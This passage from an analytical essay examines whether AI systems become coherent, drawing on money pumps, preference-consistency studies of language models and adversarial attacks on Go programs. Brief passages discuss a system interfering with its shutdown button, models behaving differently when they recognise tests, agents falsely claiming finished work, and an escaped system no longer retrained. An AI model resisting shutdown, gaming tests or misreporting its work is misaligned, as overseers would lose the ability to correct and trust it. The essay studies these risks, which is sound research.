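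His other main example is a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, chooses Mighty Muesli, and then buys it every week without thinking. The makers gradually shrink the box and raise the price. When the shopper compares the cereals again, they switch to Good Granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. The shopper could avoid this reversal by never reconsidering, but then they would keep buying the worse cereal.

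The cost of this habit falls as a share of spending for a larger buyer. Suppose a careful comparison takes £8 worth of time, and after each one the muesli becomes a worse deal by another penny a week for every box. If the shopper buys q boxes a week and reviews the choice every T weeks, the average weekly cost of reviews and bad purchases is about

8/T + 0.01qT/2

which is lowest when T = 40/√q. A household that buys one box a week should review its choice every 40 weeks, at a total cost of about 40p a week. A school that buys 25 boxes should do so every eight weeks, at a cost of about £2. The school buys 25 times as much but loses only five times as much, which gives a scaling exponent of 0.5. Neither should try to remove the inconsistency completely.

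Thorstad has to explain why his trade-off doesn't conflict with mathematical results that link coherence to accuracy. On common ways of measuring accuracy, moving incoherent beliefs towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever the truth is. For example, someone might believe a claim and its denial each to degree 0.6. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, theirs is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whichever is true. Changing both beliefs to 0.5 reduces it to 0.50.

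Thorstad answers that an agent has to choose a way of forming beliefs, and the more coherent method may be the cruder one. Someone who gives every claim and its denial a probability of 0.5 is coherent but learns nothing. Someone who studies the evidence and arrives at 0.9 for a true claim and 0.2 for its denial is incoherent, but their inaccuracy is only 0.05. They could reduce it further by adjusting the two figures to add up to 1. The theorem therefore supports making small corrections to beliefs already formed, while Thorstad warns against choosing a worse method for the sake of consistency.

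### More preferences to reconcile

A more capable agent may also have more to be inconsistent about. Bales and Thorstad both cite observations that many animals choose more consistently than people do, and Thorstad adds that researchers have found no credible evidence of incoherence in plants. Their explanation is that an agent that notices finer distinctions forms more preferences and so has more ways to contradict itself. Bales calls his own version of this argument "handwavey", and the evidence is hard to interpret because plants have very few choices to make.

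The number of preferences an agent must reconcile depends partly on how it stores them. Suppose a car buyer cares about 100 features and decides separately, for every pair, how much of one to give up for the other. That takes 4,950 exchange rates, any of which could conflict with the rest. If the buyer instead puts a price on each feature, 100 prices are enough to derive every exchange rate without contradiction. The prices may be hard to find, and a feature may be worth more in some cars than in others. But an agent that notices ten times as many features doesn't have to do a hundred times as much work to stay consistent.

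### How close is close enough

People who expect advanced agents to become coherent can reply that they never meant perfect coherence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) says only that systems will try to *approximate* rational economic behaviour. Bales accepts a weaker claim of this kind. He thinks the risk of loss will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they often meet and those where exploitation is a serious danger.

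Approximate coherence is usually enough when an agent's losses come from its own mistakes, as with the café's slightly wrong prices, but it protects less well against an exploiter. Suppose an agent repairs only flaws that cost more than £850 a year, and ignores one that comes up once a year and costs £5. Someone who finds that flaw can make it come up a thousand times and take £5,000. To keep its losses within the limit NF, the agent has to consider what each flaw could cost if somebody used it deliberately, or notice quickly when a small loss starts to repeat. Most people in the preference-reversal experiments noticed after a few rounds.

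### Avoiding losses without ranking everything

An agent can sometimes stop losing money by changing how it makes decisions, without changing its preferences. Thornley has proposed a decision rule for doing this when an agent's preferences are incomplete. *The Shutdown Problem* illustrates such preferences with a person who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown, even when one salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

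Thornley's rule is never to choose something worse than an option already turned down. Someone who has swapped an apple for an orange would therefore refuse to swap the orange for an apple worse than the first. They have to remember what they turned down, but they don't have to decide whether they prefer apples to oranges, which could save a lot of work for an agent with thousands of pairs of options it hasn't ranked. An agent that knows which offers are coming will never have to act against its preferences to follow the rule, because it can avoid any path on which every later option is worse than one it could have now.

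John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI safety researchers, argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps still has a reason to fill them. They imagine sharing a pizza and changing the topping only if both of them agree. These numbers show how much each likes three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Suppose that on half their evenings they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, which John refuses. On the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, which David refuses. John's average score is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. The agreement amounts to ranking pepperoni above anchovy and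 anchovy above mushroom, so the pair now have complete preferences over these toppings.

If they start with anchovy on three evenings out of four, David would lose by always giving it up. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for him to accept pepperoni on only a random third of those evenings. The pair then eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so each gains a quarter of a point on average. But the pair have to agree about which offers to expect, and the gain has to be worth the trouble of negotiating.

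Thornley replies in the comments on *Why Not Subagents* that the loss comes from refusing swaps without looking ahead. An agent that knows pepperoni will follow can accept anchovy first, even if it has no preference between anchovy and mushroom. An agent that never looks ahead won't realise what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth objects that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley answers that the agent can treat each course of action as a gamble and reject any that is worse than another by its own preferences. In the pizza example, this would rule out refusing every swap, since both John and David do better on average under the agreement.

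Another objection is that the rule gradually fills the gaps, because every refusal limits what the agent can choose later. Thornley accepts this but thinks filling them all might take a very long time or never happen. Sami Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a refined version of the rule prevents both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. He also shows that some gaps can survive any number of unexpected offers. For example, if someone can compare any two apples and any two oranges, but never an apple with an orange, the rule always leaves them free to choose between the best apple and the best orange. Wentworth replies that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so in practice the gaps have disappeared.

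The rule protects an agent that only wants to avoid losses whether or not the gaps last, so for that agent it hardly matters who is right. It matters to Thornley because he wants to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, and so won't use resources to prevent it. A system with complete preferences can't easily have this indifference. If it prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1, it can't be indifferent between early shutdown and each of those runs, so it will usually have some reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

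Thornley admits that he hasn't solved one part of the problem. An agent with a gap in its preferences has no particular reason to keep the gap, because filling it wouldn't lead the agent to do anything it now thinks worse. He has considered training agents to value keeping their current preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

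## Consistency measured in AI systems

Thornley hopes to train AI systems to have particular gaps in their preferences, but it isn't obvious how consistent existing systems' preferences are. Researchers have tested this mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems.

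Studies of consistency measure at least three things. Suppose a company uses a language model to book its travel. The model has conflicting preferences if it would pay to swap a train ticket for a flight, the flight for a hire car, and the hire car for the train ticket. It has conflicting probabilities if it puts the chance of a rail strike at 60% and the chance of no strike also at 60%. Its answers vary between runs if it books the train on Monday and the flight on Tuesday for the same trip. These faults can occur separately. A model that would make the same circular swaps every day has conflicting preferences, but its answers don't vary. If a model puts the chance of a strike at 30% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday, its answers vary, but its probabilities may still add up to 100% each day.

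### Preferences and model size

The best-known evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for the set of utilities that best fitted the answers. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

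Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%.

The formula more accurately predicted the choices of more capable models, and their choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected if choices were random. A consistent ranking with 1% of its pairs reversed would produce cycles at about the same rate as these models.

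Part of the improvement may come from larger models being more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in preferences sampled from each model's answer probabilities, so a model that was indifferent between all options and answered 50:50 would seem to have a cycle in a quarter of cases. But they also found that larger models valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

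Preferences can be consistent and still be terrible. The fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Robert, the hospital administrator, could apply such a ratio in every decision without contradicting himself.

### What averaging can hide

Averaging a model's answers can make it look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs fell into seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model answered twelve sets of these questions, which differed in how serious the wrongs were and which one came first.

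In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven kinds. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400. But reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Only eight sets fitted a ranking when the model had to follow it at least 90% of the time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

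When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have consistent rankings, which were nearly the same across models. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so their results may hide conflicts that a user would meet in a single conversation.

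Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object more directly to fitting one utility function. They tested seven models that anyone can download and run. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

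Their general test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the test requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task failed, even on factual questions, such as which of two cities had more people. The failures don't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose formula gives some outcomes a wider spread of utility than others. In this example, a wide spread for A could lower the rate of choosing A over C to about 75%, which fails the test without creating a cycle. But the formula can't produce the choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because no set of average utilities fits all three.

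Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings, learned from different people's writing, and that each answer draws on one of them. The combined answers can then form a cycle, like the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol on the company board. This explanation often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But Wasson and colleagues tested a similar idea on their own data and found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

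### Choices about money

A model's preferences about pet parrots and runaway cars may be only weakly related to how it spends a budget. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their average return and risk. The models never chose an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and cycles were rare. Four models had no cycles in the sets of three investments that the researchers scored, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku had them in more than 5% of sets, at about 14%.

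That is encouraging, but investments described by only two numbers are easy to rank. Adding a third, plainly inferior investment changed how strongly every model preferred one of the original two, though it should have made no difference. Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, made the models answer immediately, so neither study shows what happens when a model reasons first.

A model can also rank things sensibly and still put conflicting prices on them. Suppose a model says a customer would pay up to $200 a night for one hotel and $150 for another. If both charge $120, the customer should become indifferent between them when the better hotel raises its price by $50. If the model instead says a $20 increase would make the customer indifferent, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models for such conflicts using flights,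 flats and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They averaged repeated answers to remove random variation and still found large conflicts, particularly between these two ways of asking. People show a similar inconsistency when they price one bet higher but prefer to play the other.

Such conflicts do no harm unless the model acts on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models try harder to bring about outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure on seven models and obtained rankings that predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking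 and sometimes near the bottom.

Other models compared the entries without knowing which was which. They preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models writing the entries were told how important it was to do well, their entries won 77% of the time. These results make it doubtful that a model's stated preferences work like a person's desires. The preferences could still cause harm, because a travel-booking model would do damage through its choices, however much effort it put into them.

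### An argument that language models must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that conflicts like these come from the way language models work. A model answers a question by estimating which words are likely to come next, but choosing well requires estimating how good each option would be. Goldstein argues that predicting likely words can't always produce the choices that estimating the value of each option would.

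Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked whether B is true, and 0.8 when asked whether at least one of them is true. These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it will deny A, deny B, and affirm that at least one of them is true.

Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. A model might learn about company policy from equal amounts of writing by Alice, Bob and Carol, whose votes between each pair of three options split two to one and form a cycle. If the model gives the most common answer to each comparison, its answers will form the same cycle. If it instead picks answers at random in proportion to how common they are, its three answers will form a cycle a third of the time.

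Goldstein admits that the argument applies mainly when each question comes in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. The argument also assumes that the model is uncertain which answer comes next. A model whose training has left it almost sure that factories beat dividends won't have this problem, and the low rate of cycles in the investment experiment suggests that many choices are like that. "Never" in the title therefore refers to ideal rationality, and the argument gives no estimate of how much a real model would lose.

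Goldstein also suggests that people might be able to stop a dangerous AI system by using money pumps to drain its resources. This seems optimistic, because most people in the preference-reversal experiments caught on after a few rounds, and a system able to threaten humanity could presumably do the same by keeping a record of its trades.

### What an arbitrageur could take from a forecaster

Tests of conflicting probabilities come closer to measuring a cost, because they measure how much someone could win by betting against the model. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a method for checking forecasts that should fit together. Yudkowsky's market-maker, who put Q at 60%, R given Q at 70% and both together at 20%, illustrates the method. Suppose a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. An arbitrageur replaces the three figures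 with about 52%, 58% and 30%, which fit together because 58% of 52% is about 30%. The new figures score about 0.06 more in total whether Q fails, Q happens without R, or both happen. That guaranteed gain measures the conflict before anyone knows the outcome.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar extend the idea to any number of forecasts at once. If a model gives event i the probability pᵢ, an arbitrageur can bet an amount bᵢ on it, or against it if bᵢ is negative. Their measure is the largest profit the arbitrageur can guarantee,

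max over bets of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and the sizes of all the bets add up to no more than 1. Schervish and colleagues' rate of incoherence is the same when they add up the face values of the tickets.

In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall slightly, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two figures add up to 78.33%. An arbitrageur who splits £100 of bets equally among the three gains £1.11 whatever the price does. The measure is also the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent. Here, raising each of the two lower figures and reducing the highest by 1.11 percentage points would be enough.

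Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models price histories for 100 combinations of share and date. For each combination, they asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. Someone betting against a model's inconsistent answers could guarantee a profit, which averaged 0.2% of the amount bet against GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9% against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

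The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the older ones. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the test included much more capable models from 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran each model on its default reasoning setting, so some of the difference could come from how long the models reasoned. Even so, greater general capability evidently doesn't guarantee more coherent forecasts.

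Wider reach made the conflicts worse. When the researchers added joint questions about two shares, the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B rose by about 0.24% of the amount bet. Some increase is almost inevitable, because an arbitrageur with more forecasts to bet on can't do worse. The researchers therefore also compared sets with the same number of questions, changing only how closely the answers depended on one another. The more closely connected questions still produced more profit, by about 0.1% for two shares and 0.2% for two days. This supports the worry that an agent with wider dealings has more ways to contradict itself, though the effect is small.

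Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Adding a note such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst such note increased the profit about tenfold. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions together reduced the profit almost to zero, which fits Goldstein's point about single conversations. However, users normally ask one question at a time.

The same model's answers also show that conflict and variation are separate problems. The model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so its contradictions usually recurred from run to run, and averaging its answers did little to make them coherent.

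### Variation between runs

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, uses "incoherence" to mean variation. The idea began with an informal 2023 survey by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He asked some scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

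The survey used only eleven raters, who disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder for people to follow. He also allows that a more intelligent agent could get more done despite being less coherent, if its abilities grow fast enough.

To replace opinions with measurements, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model many times and divided its error into two parts:

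error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes average out completely.

Suppose a café lets a language model set its price, and the café loses £100e² a day when the price is e pounds away from £3.

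| Prices the model sets | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3.10 every day | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | £1 |
| £2.90 and £3.10 equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 100% | £1 |
| £3.10 and £3.30 equally often | 0.04 | 0.01 | 20% | £5 |

The model that scores as most incoherent in the table costs the café no more than the one that scores as perfectly coherent. The score describes only the kind of mistakes a model makes, so the café's owner would also need to know the total error.

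Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about how an AI system should behave. They ran each question at least 30 times and adapted the definitions of bias and variance to each kind of task.

On every task, the share of error due to variance was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more variable in the longer attempts, although these were right about as often. Allowing models to reason more had a much weaker effect, usually in the opposite direction.

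The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed about the same or rose as the models grew, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

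Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error while doing less damage. Suppose a small model's pricing errors cost the café £10 a day, £2 of which comes from variance, while a larger model's errors cost £1 a day, 60p of which comes from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 60%, but the loss from variance falls by 70%.

### Objections to the variance study

Critics have objected that this measure doesn't capture incoherence in the ordinary sense. A program that gives the same absurd answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent, and so would a model that went round the taxi tour the same way each time. A good poker player would score badly because they vary their play so that opponents can't predict it. The critics are right, and Hägele and colleagues now specify in their summary that they mean the incoherence of errors.

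Another objection is that the link with longer reasoning may be obvious. Models make more slips on harder problems, and there is no particular reason to expect them to pursue a wrong goal more consistently, so slips will make up more of the error. Comparing attempts at the same question only partly answers this objection. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, whereas a long one can reach any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models.

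Future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, according to the study. The experiments offer only weak support for this, because they used tasks with known right answers and models much less capable than the best ones today. Variation between runs could still be expensive for an organisation that runs many copies of a model. If one copy books a flight and another cancels it, the organisation pays the cancellation fee, just as the investment fund pays dealing costs when one committee sells what the other has bought.

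Averaging answers reduces this problem. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging ten prices would cut the loss in the last row of the café table from £5 to £4.10. A model that has already cancelled a flight can't use this method, because it can't go back and try again.

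### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A system can perform extremely well on average and still have a flaw that someone can exploit repeatedly. The clearest example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat.

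The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

This became known as the cyclic attack because of the ring, not because it involved cyclic preferences. KataGo always ranked winning above losing but misjudged the position. The case is relevant because ordinary play had never revealed the flaw. The attacker found it by playing KataGo repeatedly, with no penalty for losing, until a strategy worked. An exploiter with a copy of a company's purchasing model could likewise test it in private before making a real offer.

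In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend a Go program against a known attack: training it on positions from the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and building it around a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. If language models' inconsistencies are similar, removing the ones that testers have found may not protect a model from someone who searches for new ones.

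### From conflicts to costs

Most of these studies of language models count conflicts or measure their size, and hardly any estimate the harm the conflicts cause. Andrews and Sarkar come closest, but their models weren't offering bets to anyone, and the researchers describe the profit as a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return. A cycle in 1% of a model's choices could be harmless if the model faces each choice only once, but ruinous if it quotes prices to the public all day.

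Echenique and colleagues could measure inconsistency in the grocery study because they knew what each household had bought and at what prices. To do the same for an AI agent, researchers would need records of months of its real purchases, the alternatives it turned down, and the size of the budget it controlled. They would also need to know which purchases reversed earlier ones, and whether the agent stopped making a mistake after losing money by it. A company that lets AI agents do its buying could find much of this in its own accounts.

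## AI systems with far more resources than any person

A travel-booking model that wastes a penny on each decision would hardly matter to someone running one copy, but a large developer could run a million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI system as one that could run as millions of copies. Each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on its own task or together with the others.

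### One flaw in a million copies

Suppose a million copies each make 1,000 decisions a day, and an inconsistency costs a penny per decision. The loss is

1,000,000 × 1,000 × £0.01 = £10 million a day

or £3.65 billion a year. A person who made 1,000 decisions a day with the same flaw would lose £10 a day.

The total is so large because every copy makes the same mistake. If each copy misjudged prices at random, paying a penny too much as often as a penny too little, the errors would mostly cancel. Over a day's billion decisions, the developer would usually end up no more than about £650 better or worse off.

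Because the copies share software, one repair can also fix them all. If retraining and testing the model cost £5 million, the developer would recover the money in half a day. Fixing a flaw that cost only a seven-hundredth of a penny per decision would still recover it within a year. The retailer had no such advantage, because each of its 10,000 branches needed its own consultant.

A repair may not reach every copy, though. If people have downloaded the model to their own computers, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make them install it. A repair can also miss part of the flaw. When Tseng and colleagues attacked the Go programs they had tried to protect, most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular positions without correcting the underlying flaw.

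Different companies' systems can share a flaw too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, so many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones. Even separate models learn from overlapping text, some of it written by other models. The attack that Wang and colleagues developed against KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

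Researchers call this problem *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that it makes the usual advice to try somewhere else less useful. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse only one good borrower in a thousand. If they use the same model, all three refuse one in ten, and no bank picks up the good borrowers that another wrongly refused.

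### Practising on a copy

Someone who tries to exploit a person gets only a few chances before the person becomes suspicious, but they can test thousands of offers on one copy of an AI system and use whatever works on the other copies. Suppose it costs £100,000 to find a flaw that yields £1 from each copy. The search would lose money if there were only one copy, but a million copies would bring in £1 million. Exploiting a million people with different habits would require a new search for each person.

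Most people in the preference-reversal experiments learned from their losses, but a copy of an AI system that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can lose money in the same way every time. If the operator keeps a central record of trades, a handful of losses might be enough to protect all the copies.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run these tests in private. They don't need to work out what the numbers mean, because they can present offers to the model and see which it accepts.

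Being easy to test can help an agent as well as harm it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes all $150,000. If Alice has no way to check whether the assistant is honest, she keeps her money in the bank.

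Suppose Alice can now pay $7,000 to run a copy of the assistant and see what it will do. The game then has an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice checks five times out of six, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If the check cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would check just as often.

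In a zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, only the side that runs the simulation can benefit from it. A money pump is zero-sum in money terms, and so is haggling between two parties who already want a deal. Suppose a buying agent would pay up to £100 for something that cost the seller £60. They might normally settle at about £80, but a seller who has tested a copy of the agent can hold out for £100. The agent would then pay £20 more even if its preferences were perfectly coherent.

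These results assume that the AI either can't tell when someone is simulating it or can't act on that knowledge. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Most outsiders will also know less than Alice does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes access to the other program's exact code as a strong assumption, and instead studies programs that receive only partial information.

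### Repairs that don't depend on the system's wishes

Developers can retrain an AI system to remove a flaw even if the system doesn't want to remove it or can't. Bales describes three pressures that make AI systems more competent as people develop them: developers work on them directly, people keep and pay for the systems that perform best, and AI helps to improve later systems, for example by producing training data.

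These pressures work best on flaws that affect somebody's results. If a preference cycle makes a travel-booking model buy three tickets for one trip, users will soon complain. But retraining could leave a cycle in the model's preferences among minerals in place for years, because the model never buys minerals and nobody would have reason to complain.

### One dominant system

How much a powerful system loses through incoherence, and how soon anyone repairs that incoherence, depends on who else is around. If one system controls far more than anyone else and nobody can exploit it, it no longer loses anything to outsiders. If one of its copies takes money from another, the money stays inside the system, which loses only the effort the copies spent.

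An AI system with far more resources than any person can still undo its own work or pay different prices for the same result. If it spends £1 trillion a year and puts a tenth of that into projects that achieve half as much per pound as the rest, it wastes the equivalent of £50 billion a year. No competitor will overtake it because of this waste, and if it has escaped its developer's control, nobody will retrain it. It will then fix the flaw only if it notices the waste and its own goals give it a reason to. Expensive inconsistencies could therefore last longest in the systems with the most resources.

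### Several rivals

If there are several capable systems, each has a reason to look for flaws in the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may find a flaw in the agent it is dealing with and build a strategy around it, most easily when it is the more capable of the two. The exploited agent loses money and may also fall behind its rivals year after year, so the pressure to repair such flaws is strong.

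The pressure to become coherent is much weaker if all the rivals run on the same model. They share the flaw, so it puts none of them behind the others, although an outsider who discovers it can take money from them all. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from being lied to. The same analysis describes agents that claim to have finished work they haven't done, or that build trust over many deals and break it when the stakes are highest.

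Rivals can also waste resources when all of them are coherent. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the whole service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's score is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 points if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 points if the parts are equal.

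If both choose 7, each scores 9. But either could score 10 by dropping to 6, and the other would then do better by dropping to 5. This continues until both choose 0 and score 2 each, and the customer gets a worthless service even though both agents care mainly about its quality.

Copies might avoid this kind of outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler game with the same problem, and Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program for it that cooperates only with an identical program. If both sides use this program, neither gains by switching to another. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that this arrangement is fragile, because two companies' programs will rarely match exactly.

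### A deployed system whose owners pay

Most AI systems today spend other people's money. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which AI agents negotiated for consumers and sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. Such losses can come from exploitation, reversed decisions or inconsistent prices. The system itself loses nothing, so Omohundro's argument that an agent will repair itself to save its own resources doesn't directly apply.

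The pressure to repair the flaw depends on whether the people losing money can see the loss and act on it. If one company loses the whole £10 million a day, it will probably demand a correction within the week. If the same loss is spread across a billion customers at a penny a day each, each loses £3.65 a year and may never notice. A contract requiring the developer to refund such losses would help, because only the developer can repair all the copies at once.

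### When every extra pound matters equally

An AI system might value each pound as much as the last, like the charity that can always save another life for £3,000. If such a system controls £1 trillion and wastes 0.1% of it, the lost £1 billion would have saved more than 330,000 people.

A goal with no upper limit also gives a system more reason to make repairs early. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique of the variance study, compares such repairs to capital investment. Suppose a system's resources would grow by 10% a year, but its incoherence reduces this to 9%, and removing the incoherence would use up 5% of its resources. If it made the repair, it would be ahead by the end of the sixth year, and after a century it would have about 2.4 times as much as if it had left the flaw alone. A system that only has to keep one city's lights on,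 and already has enough resources to do it, would gain nothing from the same repair.

The goal therefore matters most for the dominant system, because no one else pressures it to become more coherent. Rivals would pressure each other anyway, though a goal of this kind gives each of them a reason to keep looking for the others' flaws however many resources it gains. The goal matters least for the deployed system, because the developer decides what to repair.

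Real AI systems may not have a single, narrow goal that they pursue relentlessly, though Amodei thinks theories of AI risk often assume this. He says research at his company has found models to be much more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations that they learn from human writing.

### Capability multiplied by coherence

An incoherent system can still be extremely powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests a rough rule:

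effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose one system can do the work of a million people, but its copies are so badly coordinated that only 2% of their effort serves a common purpose. Another can do the work of 10,000 people, and 95% of its effort serves a common purpose. The large system has an effective capability of 20,000 people and the small one 9,500, so the large system is still more than twice as powerful. The two would be equally powerful only if the share of the large system's effort that serves a common purpose fell to 0.95%.

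The rule also shows when growth stops helping. If a tenfold increase in total capability halves the coherent fraction, effective capability still rises fivefold. More generally, if total capability is C and the coherent fraction falls in proportion to C^(−b), effective capability grows in proportion to C^(1−b), so it keeps rising as long as b is below 1. We can't estimate b from Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which collected rankings of intelligence and coherence rather than measurements. He recommends measuring effective capability by experiment.

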